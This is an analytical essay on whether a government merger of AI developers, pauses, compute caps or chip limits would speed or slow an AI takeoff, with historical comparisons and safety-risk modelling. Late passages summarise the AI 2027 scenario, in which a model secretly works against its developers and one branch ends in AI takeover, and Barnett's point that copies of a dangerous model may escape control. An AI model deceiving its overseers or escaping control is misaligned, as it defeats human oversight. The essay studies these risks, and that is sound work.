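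Investors already have reasons to consider this risk. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic warned in its listing prospectus that the government might repeat measures like June's export restrictions. The company said such measures could harm its reputation with customers and investors whatever the outcome. If investors take the risk seriously, raising money for chips becomes more expensive, even if the state never acts. However, the warning doesn't show that anyone has invested less. Companies routinely disclose such risks, and Anthropic could still be worth $2 trillion when it lists.

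Companies' responses would also depend on what they expect the state to take. Cloud companies own many of the data centres that developers use, and they might keep building if they expected a takeover to affect only the developers. The government could encourage them by promising to pay market prices for any capacity it used. Compensation for buildings and chips, but not for a developer's models or its place in the race, would keep compute growing while still giving developers a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, this would produce a faster takeoff than either full compensation or none.

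## Does pooled compute outweigh lost efficiency?

A government project that merged the leading developers would have far more chips than any one of them, but it would probably use them less efficiently. Whether its research would be faster depends on how many more chips it has, how much efficiency it loses, and how much additional compute speeds up research. Gan's equation gives a way to weigh these factors against one another.

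### The break-even loss

Gan solves his equation only for a change in the research share, but the same steps work for a merger. Suppose that on the day takeoff begins, a project has $m$ times the research compute of the leading private developer and loses a fraction $b$ of its research productivity. On any given date and at any given capability level, it then moves $(1-b)m^{\varepsilon}$ times as fast. Getting from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes a fixed quantity of research, which the private developer accumulates in $T_0$ months and the project in $T$ months:

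$$(1-b)\,m^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\gamma T}-1\right) = e^{\gamma T_0}-1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity. Compute doubles every six months, so with an elasticity of 0.5, research capacity doubles every twelve, which makes $\gamma$ equal to $\ln 2/12$ a month. Rearranging gives

$$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \frac{e^{\gamma T_0}-1}{(1-b)\,m^{\varepsilon}}$$

The table uses a $T_0$ of 18 months. It compares an $m$ of 4.5, the middle of Berg and Ho's estimate for consolidation, with an $m$ of 3, which is what three equal companies would get by merging.

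| Productivity lost | Takeoff with 4.5 times the compute | Takeoff with 3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 months | 12.5 months |
| 10% | 11.6 months | 13.4 months |
| 30% | 13.9 months | 15.9 months |
| 50% | 17.3 months | 19.7 months |
| 60% | 19.9 months | 22.4 months |

The project is exactly as fast as the private developer when $(1-b)m^{\varepsilon}$ equals 1, so the break-even loss is

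$$b^{*} = 1 - m^{-\varepsilon}$$

With 4.5 times the compute, the break-even loss is 53%, so a project could be a little less than half as productive as the company it replaced and still finish takeoff on the same date. With 3 times the compute, it is 42%. Neither figure depends on the assumed 18-month takeoff, because $T_0$ cancels out. The number of months a merger saves does depend on how long takeoff would last, which nobody knows.

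Several moderate losses can together halve a project's productivity. If strict security, slow decisions and staff departures each reduce it by a fifth, the project keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. It would then finish in about 17 months, which would hardly justify a merger. A fourth loss of the same size would make it slower than the private developer.

The most important question about friction is how much of it would last, because temporary losses matter much less than permanent ones. Suppose the project made no progress while it combined teams and code, but its chips kept arriving. If it then reached full productivity with 4.5 times the compute, it could stand still for almost twelve months and still finish within 18. The private developer would have covered only about 28% of the capability index by the end of that standstill, because progress is slow at the start. A project that also lost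 30% of its productivity permanently could stand still for about eight months and still meet that deadline.

The result also depends on how the project uses its chips. If it raised the share of compute used for research from 50% to 90%, it would have 8.1 times the research compute, and the break-even loss would rise to 65%. If officials instead took half of its research compute for military work, the effective $m$ would fall to 2.25 and the break-even loss to 33%.

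### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the project's compute keeps doubling every six months. Slow purchasing or the loss of private investment could slow that growth. If the project's chips doubled only once a year, the break-even productivity loss would fall from 53% to 37%, and takeoff would last 12.4 months even with no loss of productivity. The project's advantage in chips would also shrink every month, because a private developer would have added chips faster had the project not existed.

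The equation also uses the same research elasticity for a small increase in compute and for a sudden jump to 4.5 times as much. Some work cannot go faster with more chips, such as the smaller runs that Berg and Ho expect developers to carry out before each large one. A project would meet this limit most often near the end of takeoff, when the equation implies that it would cover half the capability index in a few months or less. If each new model needed several weeks of training, this last stretch would take longer than the equation predicts, with or without a merger, and the merger would save less time.

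$b$ is the net effect of everything that changes productivity. Sharing the companies' secrets raises productivity, so a project with wide internal access and few departures might have a negative $b$ at first. $b$ would also change over time, because clearances matter most early in takeoff and limits on using the newest models matter most late.

Finally, Gan's equation has only one kind of research compute, but developers use chips to train models, to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. A merger could increase the compute for all three, but the gain from each may differ.

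### How strongly research responds to compute

Gan assumes the elasticity of 0.5, and the break-even loss is sensitive to it.

| Research elasticity | Break-even loss with 2 times the compute | With 3 times | With 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 78% |

If the exponent on compute is 0.25, a 30% productivity loss would cancel almost all of the gain from 4.5 times the compute. If it is 0.75, the project could lose two thirds of its productivity and still roughly break even.

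Companies' spending gives an indirect estimate of how much compute contributes to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a company spending its money well buys chips and hires researchers until an extra dollar on either adds the same progress. Each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest was compute, its elasticity would be as high as two thirds. At two thirds, a project with 4.5 times the compute could lose 63% of its productivity before it fell behind.

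That is probably too high. Some of the other two thirds pays for things other than chips, and parallel teams sometimes duplicate one another's results, so doubling research effort may not double progress. The companies' spending has also changed a great deal since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers now spend on running AI researchers.

The same paper reports that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. OpenAI evidently values experiments highly, since it could have spent the money on other things. These figures don't show whether a company with many more researchers, human or artificial, could manage with fewer experiments.

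### Whether compute limits automated research

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs can replace each other fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when inputs are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements, meaning a shortage of one holds back the other.

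Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also counted how many experiments each company could run at the scale of its newest models. This gave an estimate of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They do not know which estimate is right.

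Both versions rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's research compute, which was a third of its training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The elasticity of substitution strongly affects whether AI progress would accelerate without new chips, but it has less effect on how much a merger would speed up progress. In Whitfill and Wu's first version, if AI did nearly all the research, 4.5 times as many chips could run 4.5 times as many AI researchers and experiments. Research effort would then rise 4.5-fold whether or not researchers and experiments could replace each other. The pace of progress would rise by less than that only to the extent that the extra researchers duplicated one another's work.

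If large experiments limit research, it also matters how the project uses its chips. If it trained models 4.5 times larger and tested its ideas at that scale, it could run no more tests than the private developer could run on its smaller models, but if it kept its models the same size, it could run 4.5 times as many. A project that wanted a fast takeoff might therefore do better to delay the much larger training run that a merger would make possible.

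People who expect a bottleneck often use the economy outside AI as a guide. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, sets out this objection, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is today.

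That limit would slow takeoff, but it would also make a merger more valuable. The limit comes from the fixed stock of chips, so it rises in proportion to them. By the same formula, 4.5 times the compute would raise the maximum from 6 times today's speed to about 27 times, before any loss to duplicated work. People who expect scarce chips to slow takeoff therefore have reason to expect more from pooling them than people who think clever AI researchers can work around the shortage.

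The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* took a position in between. They thought experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that AI could get much more out of the same compute by designing experiments better, choosing projects more carefully and working at smaller scale. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. At the lower end, a merger could increase the pace about as much as automation would, and at the upper end it would add comparatively little.

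### Evidence from past improvements in AI

The history of AI algorithms gives mixed evidence on how much compute matters to algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if every developer had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, extra compute might not speed it up dramatically either, and the elasticity could be well below 0.5.

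However, his list counts every improvement equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two improvements could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both depended on scale. Developers' compute grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so the apparently steady progress in ideas may partly have come from using more chips. If so, a merger would bring forward improvements that help only in larger models, and its benefit would be greater than Barnett's count suggests. This extra benefit would come only once, because a merger is a one-time increase in the scale of the largest project.

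Finding improvements that help at large scale doesn't have to take much compute, because researchers can test an idea on several small models and extrapolate. A company would still need many chips to benefit from the idea, so a project's extra chips would help it build better models but might not help it find better methods.

A project could also gain capability from its chips by training a larger model with the methods it already has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. The length of task a model can complete rises steadily with its training compute, at about the same rate in both families. Gan's equation includes the gain from larger training runs only indirectly, as part of the response to research compute.

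### A gain that grows during takeoff

A single elasticity may be the wrong way to describe takeoff, because the work AI can do changes along the way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks, some of which AI can do and others only people can. All the tasks are needed, so the ones only people can do slow the rest. Compute in the model means the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that this doesn't include shortages of compute for experiments or training.

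The next table uses his formula to estimate what 4.5 times the chips would add at different stages. It assumes that the number of people stays the same, that a company starts by spreading people and AI evenly across the tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, as in his baseline.

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Research output with 4.5 times the chips |
|---|---|
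| 50% | 1.8 times as much |
| 80% | 2.9 times as much |
| 99% | 4.4 times as much |

When AI can do only half the tasks, most of the extra AI researchers have to wait for people, and the merged project could lose 44% of its productivity before it was worse off than the company. When AI can do almost everything, the project could lose 77%. These figures ignore duplicated work, which would lower them, and the rival companies' researchers, who would relieve the shortage of people if enough of them stayed.

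The extra chips therefore help least early in takeoff, when staff departures hurt most. A project that lost many of its best people before AI could replace their judgement might gain almost nothing from a merger for some months, then speed up sharply.

Tadepalli also estimates whether software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, with no new chips or people. This happened in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading that as a probability. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to do more research on the tasks AI has already taken over. The second condition was harder to meet in 80% of the simulations. His central estimate is that each doubling of total research effort multiplies AI's efficiency by about 2.1, slightly more than the doubling needed. The 95% interval for this return runs from less than half to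 two and a half times what is needed.

So in his model, progress is more likely to be limited by the number of AI researchers the available chips can run, and a merger raises that number immediately. If efficiency then improved too slowly to sustain the acceleration, the boost from the project's chips would be temporary, but the project would still be ahead of where a private developer would have been.

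On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have recently gained around 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent effect at around 9% and say it seems to be rising. While the effect is below that threshold, faster progress requires more chips or more people, so a government that controls the chips has more influence over the pace.

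Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of the researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Before deciding on a merger, a government could require companies to answer that question.

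For now, an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.8 seems a reasonable guess for the middle and later parts of takeoff. With 4.5 times the compute, the break-even loss would then be between 45% and 70%. The break-even loss could be much lower early on, or if the largest company already holds a third or more of the country's chips.

### What the atomic bomb shows about lost efficiency

No one has measured $b$ for AI, so the only evidence comes from other research that states have run or directed. Measuring a project's lost efficiency requires something to compare it with, but in many of the best-known cases the state built up a field that barely existed, so there is little to compare. A merger of AI companies would instead absorb a field that is already moving quickly.

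The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a government AI project. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first bomb exploded 34 months later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. But there was no private race to build a bomb, and the government's first grant for the physicist Enrico Fermi's experiments, in 1940, was $6,000. The project was fast mostly because it went from almost no resources to enormous ones, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a state reorganises companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

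The Manhattan Project is more informative about secrecy. Groves strictly compartmentalized information, and Leo Szilard, a physicist who had urged the government to take up the bomb, blamed this for months of delay. The physicist Edward Condon left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos within weeks, partly because of compartmentalization. Groves believed it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, held open discussions there so that scientists could help with one another's problems.

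One well-documented delay involved a method of enriching uranium that relied on differences in temperature. The US Navy was developing it, but the army's project largely ignored it until Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to it in the spring of 1944. The army then built a plant within months and used its output to feed another enrichment process. Groves later admitted that he would have started much sooner if he had understood the method's potential, and that this would have appreciably increased uranium production in mid-1945.

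If secrecy added six months to the project's 34-month duration, it slowed the project by about 18%. If it added a year, the loss was about 35%. Both are below the 53% break-even loss, though a one-third loss would use up most of the gain from pooling at an elasticity of 0.5. These figures are illustrative, since Szilard could not measure the delay and opposed the system he was describing. Physicists also needed fewer experiments per day than AI researchers do, so the same rules might slow AI research more.

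### Wartime research outside the bomb project

Most American war research was organized differently. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities and spent roughly half a billion dollars. The office chose the problems, and researchers usually stayed with their employers. Using records of these contracts, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that places and technologies that received more money produced more patents for decades. Their study measures how public money changed the location and direction of invention, so it can't show whether the office ran research faster or slower than companies would have with the same money.

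Penicillin is a useful example because private companies were already interested in it. American drug firms such as Merck, Squibb and Pfizer shared research, and a government laboratory in Illinois found a cheap ingredient that greatly increased the yield. U.S. production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, over 300 times as much. The government got much of the benefit of shared knowledge and larger resources without merging the firms. But most of the increase came from building factories for a drug that already worked and that companies had only just begun to make. AI developers already spend heavily on growth, so similar help would probably have a smaller effect.

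The wartime patent office came closer to imposing secrecy on existing private research. It ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants to keep their inventions secret and stopped examining their applications. Many of the inventions concerned electronics, radar or synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross compared the affected areas of technology with others and found that companies moved their inventive work out of the affected areas, fewer later inventions built on the secret ones, and companies had more trouble turning the secret inventions into products.

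This is good evidence that secrecy slows a field that depends on shared knowledge, but it probably overstates the loss from an AI project. Leading AI companies already keep most of their methods from one another, so a merger could increase the number of people who know each secret even if outsiders learned less. The patent evidence would apply more directly if a government left the companies separate and forbade them to publish, or if a project's compartments were so narrow that its own teams could not learn from one another.

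### Taking over a private field

American radio in the First World War is one of the closer parallels to absorbing an industry. In April 1917, the US Navy took over the country's commercial wireless stations. Radio was already a busy private industry, but companies held patents that blocked one another. A court had ruled that the Marconi company and Lee de Forest each held rights the other needed to make the best vacuum tubes, which amplified weak signals. The Navy promised to protect manufacturers from patent lawsuits on military orders. This let them combine the best designs, and they made tubes in large numbers.

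Here state control removed an obstacle that the companies had created. AI companies' secrets are a similar obstacle, since no developer can use its rivals' best methods. But radio manufacturers remained separate and kept their engineers. The Navy mainly bought equipment and ran stations, and it returned the stations to their owners in 1920. The episode suggests that a state can get some of the gain from sharing without a full merger, but it can't be used to estimate how much efficiency would be lost if the state ran the research.

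### Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of a national AI effort also point to Operation Warp Speed, the programme that the first Trump administration announced in May 2020 to produce Covid vaccines. It committed more than $10 billion and backed six candidates based on three technologies, so that one failure wouldn't stop the rest. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and used priority orders to get the companies supplies. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years.

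Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government worked with a thriving industry without absorbing it. Competing companies kept their own staff, methods and laboratories. Moderna had begun testing its vaccine on people in March 2020, two months before the programme existed, and accepted federal money to develop and manufacture it. Pfizer refused development money but accepted an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Its vaccine was authorised first, a week before Moderna's.

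Pfizer's result doesn't prove that public support made no difference to speed, because there are only two successful companies to compare and an advance order had removed much of Pfizer's commercial risk. The programme does show that a state can add resources with little loss of efficiency if it leaves companies in charge of their research. In the formula's terms, $b$ stays near zero, but $m$ barely rises. The programme also saved time by overlapping steps that companies usually carry out one after another. AI developers already overlap their work in this way, so a government could save less time by doing so.

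### Fusion

Critics of centralisation cite fusion research more often than any other example. Governments started the field in the 1950s and paid for nearly all of it for half a century. In 1968, Soviet scientists reported very good results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets, and most other countries soon concentrated on that design. The US government spent over $300 million on a different machine at the Livermore laboratory, finished it in 1986 and shut it down without running an experiment. When the members of ITER, the main international project, signed their agreement in 2006, it was due to start operating in 2016. In 2024, the project moved the start to 2034.

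One possible explanation for fusion's slow progress is that a group of scientists and officials won the competition for public money and ended the search for better designs too early, though nobody can know whether one of the abandoned machines would have worked. Another is that fusion needed magnets, electronics and manufacturing methods that did not exist yet, and that governments pooled their money because the machines had become too expensive to build alone. The private companies that entered the field recently are some evidence for the second explanation, since one of the best funded is building a tokamak with new superconducting magnets. Several others are trying different designs, as we would expect under the first explanation once governments were no longer the only source of money. Public funding in the United States also fell after the early 1980s, which partly explains the slow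 progress there.

Fusion never had a fast private industry for the state to slow down, so we can't read a value of $b$ from its delays. They do show how the losses from backing one approach build up over time, since a project that chose the wrong approach to fusion could lose decades. In an 18-month takeoff, a project would have much less time to suffer from rejecting a good idea, but also less time to notice the mistake and change course. The loss would be greatest if the project dropped a promising method early in takeoff, when each month of progress depends on relatively few human judgements about what to try.

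## How the moment of intervention changes the result

The timing of a government measure can matter as much as its content, because chips keep arriving while research is paused. A one-year halt to capability research shortens takeoff if it begins just before the Automated Coder arrives and lengthens takeoff if it begins just afterwards, even though takeoff still ends on the same day in both cases.

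### Rebound after a pause

In the 18-month scenario, if development halts for a year just before the Automated Coder and developers keep installing chips, they restart with four times the compute and complete takeoff in 11.2 months. Faster progress after a pause, due to compute that accumulated during it, is called rebound.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much later takeoff ends after a pause of $\delta$ months at its start. In his 18-month scenario the delay is

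$$D = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{\delta/12}-1}{2^{18/12}}\right)\ \text{months}$$

For a 12-month pause, $D$ is 5.2 months. A year of research with the chips available at the start of takeoff is little work by later standards. By month 18 developers have eight times as many chips as at the start, and they can make up the missing year in 5.2 months.

The next table applies the same equation to 12-month pauses that begin at other times. The top row is a rougher estimate than the others because it assumes that the equation also holds before the Automated Coder, when people do more of the research.

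| When the 12-month pause begins | Delay to the Automated Coder | Takeoff length | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the Automated Coder | 7.0 months | 13.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Just before the Automated Coder | 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Just after the Automated Coder | None | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Six months into takeoff | None | 25.0 months | 7.0 months |
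| 15 months into takeoff | None | 28.6 months | 10.6 months |

A pause that begins the day before the Automated Coder arrives leads to almost the same capabilities on the same dates as one that begins the day after. Takeoff is a year longer with the later pause only because a pause counts as part of takeoff once the Automated Coder exists. Takeoff length alone would make the earlier pause appear to speed AI up and the later one appear to slow it down.

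The more useful measures are when takeoff ends and how fast its last stretch goes. At full speed, developers cover the second half of the capability index in 2.9 months. After a pause at the start of takeoff they need 2.1 months, and after a pause that begins in month 15 they need about 1.5. A late pause delays the end of takeoff the most but leaves the least time to react once research resumes.

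Takeoff is faster after a longer pause. After two years without research, it would last 6.5 months and end about a year late. After three years, it would last only 3.6 months. The equation probably overstates the speed at that point, because a large training run takes months no matter how many chips a developer has.

Far more compute could build up during an international pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in those five years. Because this pause comes at about the end of takeoff, the rebound would speed up what comes after takeoff.

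### A cap on research instead of a halt

A government could limit how much compute goes to research instead of stopping the research. Gan calculates that halving research's share of compute on the day the Automated Coder arrives would lengthen takeoff to only 22.1 months, partly because research with half the compute still runs at 71% of its full pace.

The length of takeoff depends on when the cap begins and whether the government keeps it.

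| When developers must halve their research share | Takeoff length | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| From a year before the Automated Coder's original date until it arrives | 16.0 months | 1.2 months |
| From a year before the original date until takeoff ends | 19.8 months | 5.1 months |
| From the Automated Coder until takeoff ends | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| From month 12 of takeoff until it ends | 20.0 months | 2.0 months |

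A cap that the government lifts when the Automated Coder arrives shortens takeoff, for the same reason that a pause does. Developers reach that point about three months late with more chips, then go back to their old research share. A cap that stays in force lengthens takeoff, but it adds less time the later it begins, because less research remains to be slowed. A year-long pause, however, adds more time the later it begins. A government that waits too long for a modest cap to help would therefore have to order something much more drastic.

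### Limits on chips

If the government also stops compute from growing during the pause, there is no rebound and takeoff ends a full year late. Slowing compute growth without stopping it keeps part of the delay. If compute doubled once during the pause instead of twice, takeoff would last 14.4 months and end 8.4 months late.

Chip limits slow takeoff more if they come early. Stopping compute growth on the day the Automated Coder arrived would stretch takeoff to about 32 months, but stopping it a year later would stretch it to only 19.2 months, because developers would already have most of the chips they needed. In practice, a limit would also take time to work, since factories and data centre builders would have orders to complete.

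A government that did not want to restrict chips could limit their use after the pause. Gan shows that a developer starting a year late can follow its original path exactly with one eighth of its compute, because it has four times as many chips. Takeoff would then last 18 months, and the remaining seven eighths of the compute could serve customers or go to safety research. This costs the economy less than leaving factories idle, but it is more fragile because the chips would already exist. A company that broke the rule, or a president who cancelled it, could multiply research compute several times over within days.

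### Whether a steeper takeoff is more dangerous

Even if a pause makes takeoff steeper, it may be worthwhile if developers use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts later danger to about 36%. If developers also moved their idle research compute into safety work, they would learn about 2.2 times as fast, and a year would cut it to about 11%.

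Gan simulates such a pause, beginning six weeks into takeoff and lasting a year. Developers then return to their full research share and rush through the later stages, but the risk of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 20%. If the pause came at the start and developers kept to the original pace afterward, the risk would be 15%. So in this model the safety research affects the risk far more than the rebound does. If all the compute went to customers during the pause, the risk would be about 63%, even with the best starting date.

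These results depend on how much safety researchers would learn, which nobody has measured. If they learned a quarter as fast as Gan assumes, the pause with extra safety research would still leave a 54% risk.

In Gan's model, an early pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it. He separates state hazard, which builds up every month that an existing model is kept running, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model and depends on the size of the improvement. A developer that waits with a fairly weak model and then moves quickly through the dangerous levels builds up less state hazard. If researchers learn nothing, a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model that developers keep running while they wait is already dangerous.

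This assumes that hurrying doesn't make each improvement more dangerous. If companies made worse mistakes when they took a step in two weeks instead of two months, rebound could cancel the benefit. That is the main worry about a compute overhang, the stock of chips that builds up while rules keep developers from using them for research.

The AI Futures Project prefers delay late in takeoff, partly because better AI could help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, however, an early month of delay helps more, because what researchers learn protects everyone through all the later stages. By month 16, another month of delay at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than good. If half of early knowledge stopped applying to later models, the best time to begin a year's pause would move only to month 2, with almost no gain over pausing at once. If safety research also became three times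 as productive during takeoff, the best time would move to month 9. Waiting until then would lower the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once, a small benefit for a plan that depends on a government acting at the right moment.

### Faster algorithms before takeoff

A government might also affect takeoff by speeding up AI research years beforehand, for example by paying for work on better training methods. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that these methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to train an equally good model.

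Better methods could make the Automated Coder arrive earlier, which would work like rebound in reverse. If it arrived a year early and research productivity at each level of capability stayed the same, developers would begin takeoff with a quarter of the chips they would otherwise have. By Gan's equation, takeoff would last 26.6 months instead of 18 and end about three months sooner. The world would reach dangerous capabilities slightly earlier but would have much longer between the Automated Coder and AI that beats every expert.

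There may also be less left for AI to discover. If software can improve only so far before it reaches some limit, every improvement that people make now is one that AI can't make during takeoff. Suppose a thousandfold gain in efficiency remains. Two more years of progress at the current rate would use up a factor of nine, leaving about 110-fold. An explosion driven by software alone would then end sooner. Nobody knows how large the remaining gain is, and if it is enormous, two years of progress would make little difference.

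This is an argument against slowing algorithmic research early, but it is only about how steep takeoff would be. A government that may later want to limit AI also has to consider whether better algorithms would make that impossible.

### When restraint stops working

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He imagines rules that ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the ban, and let rival states check compliance. He worries that several trends could make such rules unworkable before anyone tries to introduce them.

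One factor is the spread of hardware. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which inspectors could find. But smuggled chips leave few records, and states that expected a ban might stockpile chips in advance. The rules could fail even if most of the world's computing power remained easy to monitor, because their success depends on the absolute number of hidden chips.

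Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tenfold drop would take about two years at the low end and about seven months at the high end. A limit that was safe when officials drafted it could therefore become useless before they finished negotiating it. New ways of training one model across many small sites would make the problem worse. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

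Whether officials act before or after a dangerous model is created matters even more. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so officials have to control far more places once it exists. Deleting it doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary training creates many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that none remain. If the developer releases the model's weights, or a thief publishes them, stopping people from using it may be impossible.

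Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor. The Automated Coder might meet that definition, and AI near the end of takeoff almost certainly would. Before takeoff, governments can control progress by controlling large training runs. If they wait until takeoff has begun, they must also monitor what the chips running finished models are doing, because AI systems can then look for better methods simply by running.

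Barnett rates some of these changes as reversible, such as companies' political influence or states' refusal to accept inspections. He rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so officials may learn of it only after passing it. He therefore recommends cheap preparations now. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places.

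His argument is strongest against a plan for a worldwide halt, which a single hidden project could defeat. He gives no dates or probabilities, and he accepts that governments willing to tolerate more uncertainty would need less of this machinery. A government that wanted only to slow its own leading developers could probably still do so fairly late, since their data centres are too large to hide, but it would have much less control over everyone following them. If Aschenbrenner is right that Washington will act only after a shocking jump in capability, it may by then be able to slow the leaders but not to stop the technology from spreading.

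### A merger in the service of a slowdown

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, contains a late intervention of this kind. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its staff then find evidence that its newest model is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese competitor is close behind, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

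In one branch the committee keeps going, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, OpenBrain locks the model down and returns to older systems that are easier to monitor. The government uses the Defense Production Act to stop the projects of other leading American companies and gives OpenBrain most of their compute. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of pooling to speed up AI, but here it helps the country slow down without losing its lead.

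Gan's equation helps explain why a late merger suits this purpose. With 4.5 times the compute, a project that wanted speed would save about seven months if it merged at the start of takeoff, but only about a month and a half if it merged in month 15. A seven-week pause to move the work to new data centres would cancel the gain from the late merger. The extra chips would be more useful for safety research. A company with 4.5 times the compute could keep up its old pace with 11% of its chips instead of 50%, and use most of the others for that research. Stopping the other American projects would also remove the company's domestic competition, which is one reason to hurry.

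Officials could return the same reserve to research at any time, so whether the merger slowed takeoff would depend on their decisions from month to month. The story's outcome also depends on the assumption that safety research would succeed quickly once the company had time for it.

By the time the fictional committee acts, OpenBrain has already trained a model that can do AI research by itself. Barnett's argument also implies that locking that model down protects the country only if no copy has left the company, and that the government would have no reliable way to confirm this itself or prove it to China.

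## How a rival state's response changes the result

The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide how fast to develop AI while a Chinese competitor is close behind, and any real American government would face the same problem. China could copy an American merger, steal its results or attack it. If the United States slowed down, China could use the time to catch up, or it could slow down too.

### What a longer lead allows

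Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about how the race with China would change if the West had one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of several. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good. It argues that the longer the American lead, the less reason the United States has to hurry. A merger that sped up American research could therefore let the United States go more slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks time is most valuable.

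Under Gan's equation, one takeoff can include both. In the 18-month scenario, a private developer reaches the halfway point of the capability index in month 15, but a project with 4.5 times the compute and no loss of efficiency would get there in just under 9 months. The project could then spend more than 9 months, instead of 3, on the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, and still finish in month 18.

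This works only if officials actually slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to give up part of its lead for safety, but Forethought warns that a pause might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even with a longer lead.

### If China merges too

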